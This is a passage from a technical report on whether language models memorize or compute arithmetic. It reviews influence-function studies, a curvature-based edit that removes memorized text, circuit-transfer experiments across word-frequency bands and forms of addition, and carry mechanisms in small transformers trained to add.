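influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

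Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and L(x) is the loss on document x, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase a quantity fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training text. Where the curvature is high, a single document can't change the weights much, because doing so would sharply raise the loss on the other documents.

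*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, ranking 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining text by their influence on each answer. The smaller model, with 7 billion weights, answered twenty questions such as (7−4)×7 and wrote out both steps. If it had looked up 7−4=3 and 3×7=21, one might expect documents containing those equations to rank high.

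Ruis and colleagues found the answers to both steps among the 500 most influential documents for only two of the twenty arithmetic questions. For factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, they found the answer in the top 500 for 55 percent. For 13 of the arithmetic questions, documents in the sample that ranked below the top 500 gave the answer to at least one step.

The influential documents more often contained arithmetic with other numbers. One page of exercises on the order of operations includes 5−3 and ranked second in influence for (5−3)×12. But the page was in the top ten for 11 of the twenty questions, so the presence of 5−3 can't explain most of its influence. We would expect this if the model had learned a procedure from such pages.

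The cut-off at 500 makes the contrast look sharper than it is. For (5+4)×2, a document containing 4+5=9 ranked 2,140th, which is still in the top 0.05 percent of 5 million. A more basic problem is that influence functions measure the effect of one document at a time. Training text must contain 7−4=3 a great many times, so removing one copy would hardly matter even if the model had memorized the equation. Common facts can still have influential sources, since documents giving the height of Mount Everest ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh, but single-digit equations are probably much more common.

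Influence rankings also don't always show where an answer came from. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer are not always those that state the fact. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of these methods on pretraining text, found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. Ruis and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the model uses a learned procedure for two-step problems, but they don't show how it gets 7−4.

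### Ranking directions in the weights by curvature

Curvature can also guide a search of the weights. Jack Merullo, who led the study of countries and capitals described earlier, worked with colleagues at the research company Goodfire to remove memorized text from OLMo 2 7B using curvature (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

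A direction in a model's weights is sharp if a slight change along it raises the loss steeply, and flat if the loss hardly changes. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharp, because a small change to the weights that store the passage ruins the recitation. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used this sharpness to identify memorized training images.

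Averaging over many passages reverses the relationship. Say that one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. The first averages 0.0001 and the second averages 1. Directions that store particular passages therefore look flat on average, while those that serve all kinds of text stay sharp. The edit uses this difference:

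1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. For a given weight matrix W, record the incoming activations a and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. Average these records into two matrices, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern in the inputs, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly the inputs contain it. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern in the outputs, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much the loss depends on it.
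4. Pair every uᵢ with every vⱼ. Each pair is a direction in W that turns the input pattern into the output pattern, with an estimated curvature of λᵢ × μⱼ.
5. Keep the sharpest pairs until they make up 60 percent of the total curvature, and remove the contribution of all the others from W.

Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25, and did not change the attention heads. The procedure doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but they used some memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

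### What the edit damages

They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to disable. The table gives accuracy in percent, and lower is better in the first two rows.

| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
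| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The curvature edit nearly eliminated recitation and did little harm to logical reasoning. The harm to arithmetic and fact recall fell in between. On the main mathematical tests, which included adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, the model kept 66 to 74 percent of its original accuracy. On multistep arithmetic, it kept only 40 percent.

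BalancedSubnet also stopped most recitation of training passages, yet it barely affected multistep arithmetic. However, it may have blocked the output while leaving the stored text in place, since the model often produced nonsense when given the start of a memorized passage. The result therefore doesn't prove that recitation and arithmetic use separate parts of the model.

Merullo and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic damage with a word problem about flocks of sheep. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but finished with 20+80+160=220 instead of 260. It got the tens digit wrong but the hundreds digit right, which requires carrying the 1 from the tens digits' sum of 16. Without the carry, the answer would have been 160.

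One example can't establish a pattern, and Merullo and colleagues did not sort the errors by carry. Their example of improved logic also needs some caution, because the edited model correctly evaluated a true-or-false expression as false but made two mistakes along the way that cancelled out.

For facts, the damage depended on frequency. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations in the test, fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. If arithmetic followed the same pattern, accuracy should fall most on sums with rare operands, but the researchers did not test this.

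### Memorized sums or rarely used machinery

Some readers took these results to mean that models memorize arithmetic. A summary of the news coverage on daily.dev, a site for software developers, said that models "recall arithmetic facts from memory instead of computing them". Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer for general readers, encourages this reading by comparing the model to people who rely on memorized multiplication tables. But it also describes the model as having a "learnt rule" for sums like 30+60, which is different from a stored answer even though the rule shares parts with memorized text.

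Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorized the problems or needs narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized directions in either case. They add that some flat directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure", such as the helix-shaped representations of numbers that other researchers have proposed.

The method can't distinguish these possibilities, because any direction that ordinary text seldom uses is flat, regardless of its function. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. Averaging over all tokens would then dilute the curvature of a direction used for every sum, and for nothing else, by a factor of 10,000. The edit could therefore remove a perfect addition algorithm because it is rarely used, just as it removes a memorized passage. Arithmetic may also be easier to damage, since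 a slight loss of precision can change a digit but may not change the choice between "true" and "false".

Measuring curvature on different text could help separate the two readings. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of data matters. The researchers trained an image classifier with 10 percent of its labels deliberately wrong, so it had to memorize those labels. In one late layer, a similar edit separated memorized labels from general ability well when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones.

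For arithmetic, researchers could measure curvature on many different sums. Directions that all sums use would become sharp and survive the edit, while a direction that stored the answer to one sum would stay flat and be removed. If the edited model could still add, it must have been using directions shared across sums. This would not rule out a stored table of single-digit sums, because many longer sums would use each entry.

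A second experiment would compare sums that appear in a model's training text with sums that don't. Researchers could search OLMo 2's public training text for sums and match those they find with absent sums of similar size, operand frequency and carries. If the model stores whole answers, the edit should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums in the text. The search would miss some formats, as it did for GPT-3, so a model trained from scratch on known sums would give a cleaner test. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a suitable design, in which researchers trained a small model on three quarters of all possible sums in a binary task and tested it on the rest.

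Such a model could also learn some wrong answers, which it can only reproduce from memory. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5 percent of them with random wrong answers. It learned to reproduce the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly. To test whether the model used a separate route for the mislabeled sums or computed the correct answer and then replaced it, they read the first digit of the answer from its activations on those sums. At the second layer, they found the correct digit about 50 percent of the time and the memorized one about 10 percent. By the next layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

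This favours replacement over a switch, although a rough estimate of the sum is often enough to get its first digit. Du and colleagues also restored the MLP activations from an earlier stage of training, before the model had memorized the wrong answers. The memorized answers largely disappeared, and the model still answered new sums correctly.

Merullo and colleagues' edit had a similar effect on an image classifier trained with 10 percent wrong labels. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label for 3.5 percent of the mislabelled training images, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Applying the same edit to a model like Du and colleagues' would test both readings. If the flat directions hold only memorized answers, the model should give correct sums in place of the planted errors, and its answers to new sums should not change. If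 the model uses those directions to add, it should fail on new sums as well.

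## Whether common and rare inputs use different circuits

If a model recalls the answers to familiar sums and computes the rest, a circuit found on sums with common operands should fail on sums with rare ones, and vice versa. Such a failure would be the third of the four grades of evidence. Makou and colleagues ran the closest test, but their main task was copying words, and they excluded digits from the experiment.

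### Copying common and rare words

Each of their prompts starts with five random words and a sixth word, the target. Ten more random words follow, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. Because the words are random, the training text is very unlikely to contain the sequence, so the model has to find the earlier copy of the five words and repeat the word that followed it.

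Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and sorted the words into bands by frequency. The most common word in a band is about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. They used four bands of 703 words each, which together cover roughly a 150-fold range of frequency. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalized, so they kept only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth set, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to how common each word is.

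They then searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. To test a connection, the search swapped its signal for the one from a corrupted prompt, in which other words from the same band replaced the repeated five. The researchers used the control set to choose the cut-off for keeping connections and applied it to every band, so differences between bands can't come from different cut-offs. They ran three searches per set in each model, each on newly drawn words, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

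The four larger models copied at least 92.9 percent of the targets correctly in every band, and only the smallest was significantly worse on rare words. The task therefore lacks the large frequency gap that Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J's arithmetic.

### Different circuits for the same job

Makou and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either one. Identical circuits have an overlap of 1. The researchers also tested transfer by keeping only the connections in one band's circuit and running the model on prompts from another band. The table shows the average overlap and the share of targets that the circuits copied correctly.

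| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands have an overlap of 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 for circuits from repeated searches within one band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Frequency does influence which connections the search keeps, since the difference in overlap is statistically significant in all five models, but that difference never exceeds 0.032. Using a circuit from one band on another lowers accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

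Redundancy among the connections probably explains most of the variation. Connections that appear in the circuits of at least three of the five sets recover at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million weights. Requiring connections to appear in all five circuits is too strict, since those connections recover only 14 percent in Pythia-1.4b. They still include most of the known copying mechanism. In that mechanism, some attention heads record which token came before each token, and others, called induction heads, use that record to find an earlier match and copy what followed it.

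These figures come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections (edges) that the search selected. Most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing connections of any part with at least one selected connection. For example, if the search selected only an attention head's connection to one MLP block, source-level evaluation also keeps the head's connections to all the later blocks. For the strict core of Pythia-1.4b, switching to source-level evaluation raises accuracy from about 0.12 to about 0.97. The extra connections could let a circuit work on inputs that its selected connections can't handle, so a source-level transfer test could miss a real difference.

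Circuits for rare words worked better on common words than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1 percent right on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands got 71.7 percent right on the rarer ones. This would fit a single route with an added part that only rare words need. But the rare-word circuits were also larger, and larger circuits may transfer better. Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun earlier in the sentence. On that task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits again worked across bands, with an advantage of at most 1.9 points on their own band.

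Copying circuits lose two or three points on other bands, which could be a faint sign of specialization. Makou and colleagues attribute the loss to the type of ablation, because it disappeared when they overwrote the excluded connections with zeros. This argument is weak for the three largest models, because their circuits hardly worked on any band after that ablation, so there was no advantage left to measure. When the researchers used average values instead of zeros, these models' circuits scored about 5 to 7 points higher on their own band than on others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Frequency could therefore still have a small effect on the circuits.

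In another experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into a prompt from a different band. The four larger models then gave the target of the prompt it was copied from at least 94 percent of the time, and the results were almost the same when both prompts came from one band. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models represent answers in the same way for all bands, but it provides much less evidence about how they find those answers.

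Makou and colleagues did find one clear effect of frequency in the complete models. They examined the model's prediction after every layer to see when it settled on its final form. It settled 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72 percent for common words. The cause is unclear. A similar delay in arithmetic could make answers less reliable for rare operands even if the model used the same circuit, because fewer layers would be left for the remaining steps.

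### A control with two known routes

Finding no difference is informative only if the tests can detect one. Makou and colleagues checked this on small transformers they had trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. They applied their search and comparisons to the six models in which ablation had already confirmed separate routes.

Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.141 by chance. The researchers also started from the connections common to all conditions, added further connections from one condition's circuit, and calculated

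transfer efficiency = gain in accuracy on other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

This was between 81 and 97 percent for the frequency bands and about −6 percent for the two rules, so connections that helped with one rule did not help with the other.

The tests can therefore detect two routes, at least in an easy case where one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The control doesn't show whether the tests would detect two routes that share many parts, as routes in a large language model might.

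A more basic problem for our question is that the copying task has only one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues point out. The model has no stored answer for a random sequence, however common its words are, so word frequency could not have made it switch to lookup. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether frequency has that effect on sums.

Makou and colleagues name further limits. They tested one family of models and used prompts without solved examples, unlike the arithmetic tests that showed a frequency gap. They treated each attention head or MLP block as a unit and kept or dropped each connection at all token positions at once, so they would have missed specialization inside a block or at particular positions. Their copying test could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

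### Circuits for different forms of addition

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests on addition itself. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered about 97 percent or more of the sums correctly in each of five forms:

- two operands, as in "10 + 50 ="
- three operands, as in "10 + 30 + 20 ="
- "What is the addition of 20 and 40?"
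- "What is the sum of 20 and 40?"
- "How much is 20 plus 40?"

They compared five pairs of forms: the two-operand form with the three-operand form, the two-operand form with the first verbal question, and the three verbal questions with one another. For each pair, they tested both circuits on both forms. They counted a transfer as a failure if the other form's circuit did worse than the form's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test questions would explain.

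Circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs of forms and in only one direction for two, and no pair failed in both. Even when transfer failed, the other form's circuit was at most about 0.03 worse than the form's own, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

Rai and colleagues give an example of one-way transfer in which a circuit for three-operand sums also works on two-operand sums, but the two-operand circuit works only on its own form. This makes sense if both use one route and the third operand requires an added part. But the asymmetry depends on how the researchers find the circuits. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection instead of testing each one separately. In their full EAP-IG results, both circuits score 0.93 on two-operand sums and 0.90 on three-operand sums. With EAP, a cruder version, the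 two-operand circuit scores 0.83 on three-operand sums, compared with 0.91 for the three-operand circuit, while the three-operand circuit shows no loss on two-operand sums.

Transfer did fail in other tasks. Of 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, seven failed in both directions. One of these tasks lists eight objects in labelled boxes and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, a circuit found on questions about the third box scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. This is some evidence that transfer tests can detect different mechanisms in a large pretrained model, which Makou and colleagues' control could not show. It also confirms that overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. The circuits for these two boxes overlapped more (0.46) than those for two-operand and three-operand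 sums (0.36), yet the sum circuits worked on each other's inputs.

None of the five forms separates sums with a carry from sums without one, or common operands from rare ones. The two-operand sums include both 10+50, which has no carry, and 27+13, which has one. The results suggest that wording has little effect on the route, but they can't show whether the attention heads that supply carries belong to a separate one.

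Pooling sums in this way could hide a second circuit. Rai and colleagues showed how this can happen by mixing equal numbers of additions and box questions. The circuit found on additions alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the circuit found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on additions. A search on the mixture returned one circuit of the same size that scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on box questions. If sums with and without a carry used different circuits, a search on all sums together might also return one circuit that works well on both.

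To avoid this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. When they mixed two-operand and three-operand sums and set the number of groups to two, the method separated the two forms perfectly without labels. Researchers could use it to test whether two-operand sums divide by carry or by frequency. They would still need to test each group's circuit on the other group's inputs, because the method also separates forms whose circuits work on each other's inputs.

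### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can also transfer merely because it consists mainly of parts the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights, using six tasks that included two-digit addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the most important 10 percent of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half the examples.

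They measured consistency and the specificity gap, both for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks and for circuits made of neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block. Consistency is the share of the parts selected for one example that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. RelP is an alternative to EAP-IG for estimating importance.

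| Parts | Method | Consistency (median, percent) | Specificity gap (average, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. Ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 of these components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific but less consistent, containing only about 4 percent of the neurons that matter for a typical example.

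Addition is a partial exception. Li and Subramani made stricter circuits from only the parts selected for all 1,000 examples, then ablated the parts of addition's circuit that another task's circuit did not share. This removed 95 percent of the models' accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so some heads or blocks matter much more for addition than for other tasks. These parts were among the most important for all 1,000 sums, which presumably included sums with and without a carry, so the models can't be using entirely separate sets of heads and blocks for the two kinds of sum.

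Two routes could still use different neurons in the same MLP block. The low consistency of neuron circuits would fit this, but it is weak evidence because the other tasks show it too. If few neurons recur from one sum to the next, even two random samples of sums with common operands may produce rather different circuits.

### What a test on sums would need

OLMo 2 would be a good model for testing whether arithmetic with common and rare operands uses different circuits, since its training text is public and every number up to 999 is a single token. Its smallest version is about as large as the biggest Pythia models that Makou and colleagues tested. Finding their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, so a similar experiment should be feasible.

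The common and rare operands should match in size, roundness and the carries they produce. The number 365 is presumably much more common than 355 because a year has 365 days. Adding 212 to each gives 577 and 567, with no carry or undecided column in either sum. The answers should also match in frequency, since models favour common outputs.

Researchers should vary operand frequency separately from whether the training text contains the equation. This gives four groups of sums, including sums of common operands that the text never adds together. If the model looks up stored sums, it should use different circuits for equations that are in the text and equations that aren't. If it instead uses different circuits for common and rare operands, even among sums absent from the text, stored equations can't explain the difference.

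Within each group, researchers would run several circuit searches and evaluate the circuits at edge level. The corrupted sums should come from the same group as the originals. Otherwise, the circuits may include parts that only respond to how common a number is. If each group's circuits fail on the other group's sums, researchers would then disable the parts specific to each group, which would provide the fourth grade of evidence.

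The comparison should include individual neurons, because the same MLP blocks could both store answers and add digits. A difference between common and rare sums would be evidence of different circuits only if it is larger than the difference between two samples of common sums.

The experiment would also need a positive control. Researchers could train a copy of the model to memorize random answers to expressions with an invented sign, such as "365 @ 212 =". The operands would be the same as in the real sums, but the answers could only come from memory. If the tests could not distinguish these expressions from ordinary addition, they would probably also miss a switch to lookup for common operands.

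## Small transformers trained only to add and subtract

Language models learn arithmetic from a huge body of mostly unrelated text. When researchers train a small transformer only on sums, they know what is in its training data, and the model has few enough parts to test one at a time. Such models show what an addition algorithm can look like inside a transformer, and how differently it can process sums with and without carries.

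### Looking two columns to the right

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It writes six digits from left to right, with a leading zero where necessary, as in 11111+22222=033333. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so memorized answers can't explain why the model does well on new ones.

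It works out each answer digit separately, in a single step just before writing it. For the thousands digit, the steps are:

1. One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
2. Another head checks whether the hundreds column sums to 8 or less, to exactly 9, or to 10 or more.
3. The remaining head checks whether the tens column produces a carry.
4. The MLP block combines these results into the answer digit.

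The heads can produce 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of results. Quirke and Barez believe the MLP block has memorized the right digit for each combination, though they did not test this. If so, the model uses a small lookup table inside a procedure that works on new sums, much as a child uses single-digit facts.

With tᵢ for the column sum, as before, the model's rule is

sᵢ = (tᵢ + k) mod 10

where k is 1 if tᵢ₋₁ ≥ 10, or if tᵢ₋₁ = 9 and tᵢ₋₂ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

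Ablation supports this division of labour. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds digits raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

Because the rule extends only two columns to the right, it handles carry chains of length 1 and 2 but no longer ones. In 77778+22222=100000, the units sum to 10 and the other four columns each sum to 9. If the model applied the rule to every digit, it would write 099000, since the carry would reach only the tens and hundreds digits. The model calculates the first two digits slightly differently, in a way that Quirke and Barez did not work out. They predicted from their analysis that long chains would cause errors, then confirmed it on sums such as 445+555=1000.

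About 1.35 percent of random five-digit sums contain a chain of length 3 or more. A later reproduction of the one-layer model got 1.26 percent of sums wrong, close to what we would expect if it failed only on those sums. The model therefore computes its answers, but with an incomplete algorithm.

### A carry that can cross any number of columns

A later project extended this work to models with two or more layers. The smallest design that clearly reduced the errors had two layers with three heads each. Adding heads to a single layer did not help. A second layer lets the model use results the first layer stored, instead of working only from the original digits.

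By studying the accurate models, the researchers derived an exact method for adding from left to right. It uses these quantities for each column i:

- The plain digit is aᵢ = tᵢ mod 10, the last digit of the column sum.
- The carry status pᵢ is 0 if tᵢ ≤ 8, 1 if tᵢ ≥ 10, and "undecided" if tᵢ = 9.
- The resolved carry rᵢ is equal to pᵢ if pᵢ is 0 or 1. If pᵢ is undecided, rᵢ is equal to rᵢ₋₁, the resolved carry of the column to the right. Nothing enters the units column, so an undecided units column resolves to 0.
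- The answer digit is sᵢ = (aᵢ + rᵢ₋₁) mod 10, and the extra digit at the front is the resolved carry of the leftmost column.

The resolved carry is the same as the carry in school addition, but the model can record each column's status as soon as it has read both digits, then resolve the undecided columns as more digits arrive. The table applies this method to 555555555+444444448, with columns numbered from 0 at the right.

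| Column | Digits | Column sum | Plain digit | Carry status | Resolved carry | Carry coming in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 to 1 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 9 | undecided | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

As the model reads the second operand, each 4 adds another column whose carry is undecided, so after eight of them the first digit of the answer could still be 0 or 1. The final 8 produces a carry in the units column, which resolves all eight columns and makes the answer 1000000003. If the last digit were 4 instead, the units would also sum to 9, every carry would be 0, and the answer would be 0999999999.

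The one-layer model also distinguishes columns that sum to 9, but it doesn't compute a resolved carry. It can detect whether the next column sums to 9 and whether the one after that produces a carry, but it can't check any columns beyond those. The researchers wrote the full method as an ordinary program for five-digit numbers, and the program completed a million additions without an error.

### One algorithm, many implementations

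The project covered 46 models that work on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. Twenty-nine models made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions on each operation they had learned, including 13 of the 16 addition models but only 2 of the 7 subtraction models.

An automated search, backed by ablation, found parts that handle the same quantities in all the accurate models. The researchers ran their most detailed interventions on only four of these models: an addition model and a mixed (addition and subtraction) model for six-digit numbers, and the same pair for eight-digit numbers. In all four, swapping the carry signal between two questions changed the answer digit as the algorithm predicts. In a separate test on addition models of five sizes and on mixed models, the researchers gradually blended a signal for "no carry" into one for "carry".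 The answer digit jumped from one value to the other instead of changing gradually, so the last step treats the carry as either present or absent.

These results confirm that the models deliver a resolved carry and add it to the plain digit, but they do not identify an attention head that selects the column that determines the carry. The carry is also harder to read from the activations in models for ten or more digits.

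Models vary a good deal in how they implement the algorithm. The head that determines a column's carry status in one model may do something else in another. Some models split the plain digit between two heads, and some also calculate whether tᵢ ≥ 10, which the carry status already covers. One five-digit model recomputes the carry into the hundreds from the digits and uses its earlier, resolved value only when the two disagree. It may have learned the short-range check first, which is usually enough, and added the exception later.

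Many parts also have duplicates, so disabling one does little harm, while disabling all the parts that share its function does a lot. Different sets of parts can do the same job, as in Makou and colleagues' Pythia circuits.

### Subtraction with the same parts

Subtraction also has undecided columns. If the two digits in a column are equal, the column borrows from the one on its left only if the one on its right borrows from it. In 452−256=196, the units column borrows from the tens column, where both digits are 5, so the tens column has to borrow from the hundreds.

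Models that learn both addition and subtraction mostly use the same parts for both. In one experiment, the researchers started a mixed model from the weights of a smaller addition model. The trained mixed model used 96 parts, counting an attention head or MLP block separately at each token position, and 48 of them came from the addition model. Of those 48, 42 still contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with a positive answer, and 29 to subtraction with a negative answer. Models trained from scratch on both operations shared parts similarly.

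These models calculate digits for several operations at once and then select one. When researchers changed the signals that make this selection in a six-digit model from subtraction to addition, the model wrote the correct digit of the sum in 96 percent of cases. The plus or minus sign therefore determines which result the model selects, while the operations share most of the machinery.

When the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit they had mapped, the model still chose the right sign but got some subtraction digits wrong. The circuit was missing heads that deliver the borrow. Tests of single heads had missed them because they duplicate one another. Patching any one of them did almost nothing, while patching them together changed the digit every time. Restoring about ten parts brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94 percent.

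### Deciding on a carry and adding it

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) examined how a model's layers divide the work of carrying. The main models have two layers with two heads each and add numbers that total less than 1,000. Unlike a language model, they use the whole question at every position and output all the answer digits at once. Six models with different random starting weights all reached perfect accuracy after training on 30 percent of the possible sums.

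The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, the attention heads use results from the columns to the right to determine where a carry belongs. The MLP block then adds the 1. One head always mattered more than the other for placing the carry, so Kruthoff calls it the decision head.

The table shows how often the hundreds digit was correct after ablation, averaged over the six models. The example sums are this report's own illustrations.

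| Type of sum | Example | Decision head ablated | Final MLP block ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 246+152 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Carry into the tens only | 246+125 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Carry into the hundreds only | 252+163 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Carries into both | 276+155 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Carry through an undecided column | 246+155 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Ablating the decision head damages only hundreds digits that should receive no carry, while ablating the MLP block mainly damages those that should. The wrong digits are almost all off by exactly one, because the model adds an unneeded carry without the decision head and leaves out a needed one without the MLP block. It still adds the two hundreds digits correctly in both cases, so sums with and without a carry must share that step, even though the pattern of damage looks like a double dissociation.

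A part needed only for sums without a carry would normally suggest that the model has a separate route for those sums. But a model with a single route can also have such a part if it tends to carry by default and the part suppresses the carry. To distinguish the two designs, researchers need to examine what the wrong answers are as well as count them. Removing a separate route should disrupt the column sum itself, rather than shift it by one as an unwanted carry would.

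The size of the effect may also depend on how the head was ablated. Kruthoff set its output to zero rather than to its average value, and the later MLP block may happen to treat zero as a weak signal to carry. The six models differed widely on the sums that this ablation damaged.

In a finer ablation of one model, disabling about 86 of the 128 neurons in the final MLP block stopped all carrying but left the digits that needed no carry correct. Small models that write from left to right, as language models do, divided the computation similarly. In three-layer models, however, ablating any single head in the last two layers had no significant effect, probably because several heads together determine whether to carry.

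### Conditional steps belong to the algorithm

Any model that follows the rule "add 1 if a carry comes in" must do something different when there is a carry. Kruthoff compares the two-layer model to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. The last gate in this circuit changes the result only when the carry is 1. Bypassing that gate would break additions with an incoming carry and leave the others working, even though the circuit handles every input by the same method.

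A small model can skip the carry step, which makes the difference even easier to see. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two four-layer transformers with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers. One was an ordinary transformer. The other could open or close each attention connection between two positions, and the training penalized it for keeping more of them open.

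Both models gave correct sums in the examples shown. The ordinary one spread its attention over many positions, which made its method hard to follow. In the first layer of the penalized model, each answer digit attended to the two operand digits in its column. In the second layer, it attended to the carry only if there was one. The evidence is limited to attention patterns for a few sums, with no ablations to confirm them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a connection that transmits "no carry" incurs the same penalty as one that transmits a carry, and the model can do without the "no carry" connection.

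A circuit search on this model would probably find an extra connection for sums with a carry, even though the model uses one algorithm throughout. The ordinary transformer learned the same task without such a clear difference, so whether a connection is inactive on easy sums may depend more on the training penalty than on the algorithm.

A difference between carry and no-carry sums therefore doesn't refute the claim that a model has learned an algorithm. Better tests are whether the same parts add the digits in both cases, and whether the carry step works for every pair of digits that sums to 10 or more. If the step worked for 6+5 but not for 7+4, or only with familiar operands, that would count against a general algorithm. The same reasoning applies to the attention heads in pretrained models that matter mainly when a sum has a carry.

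### Carry values on a ring

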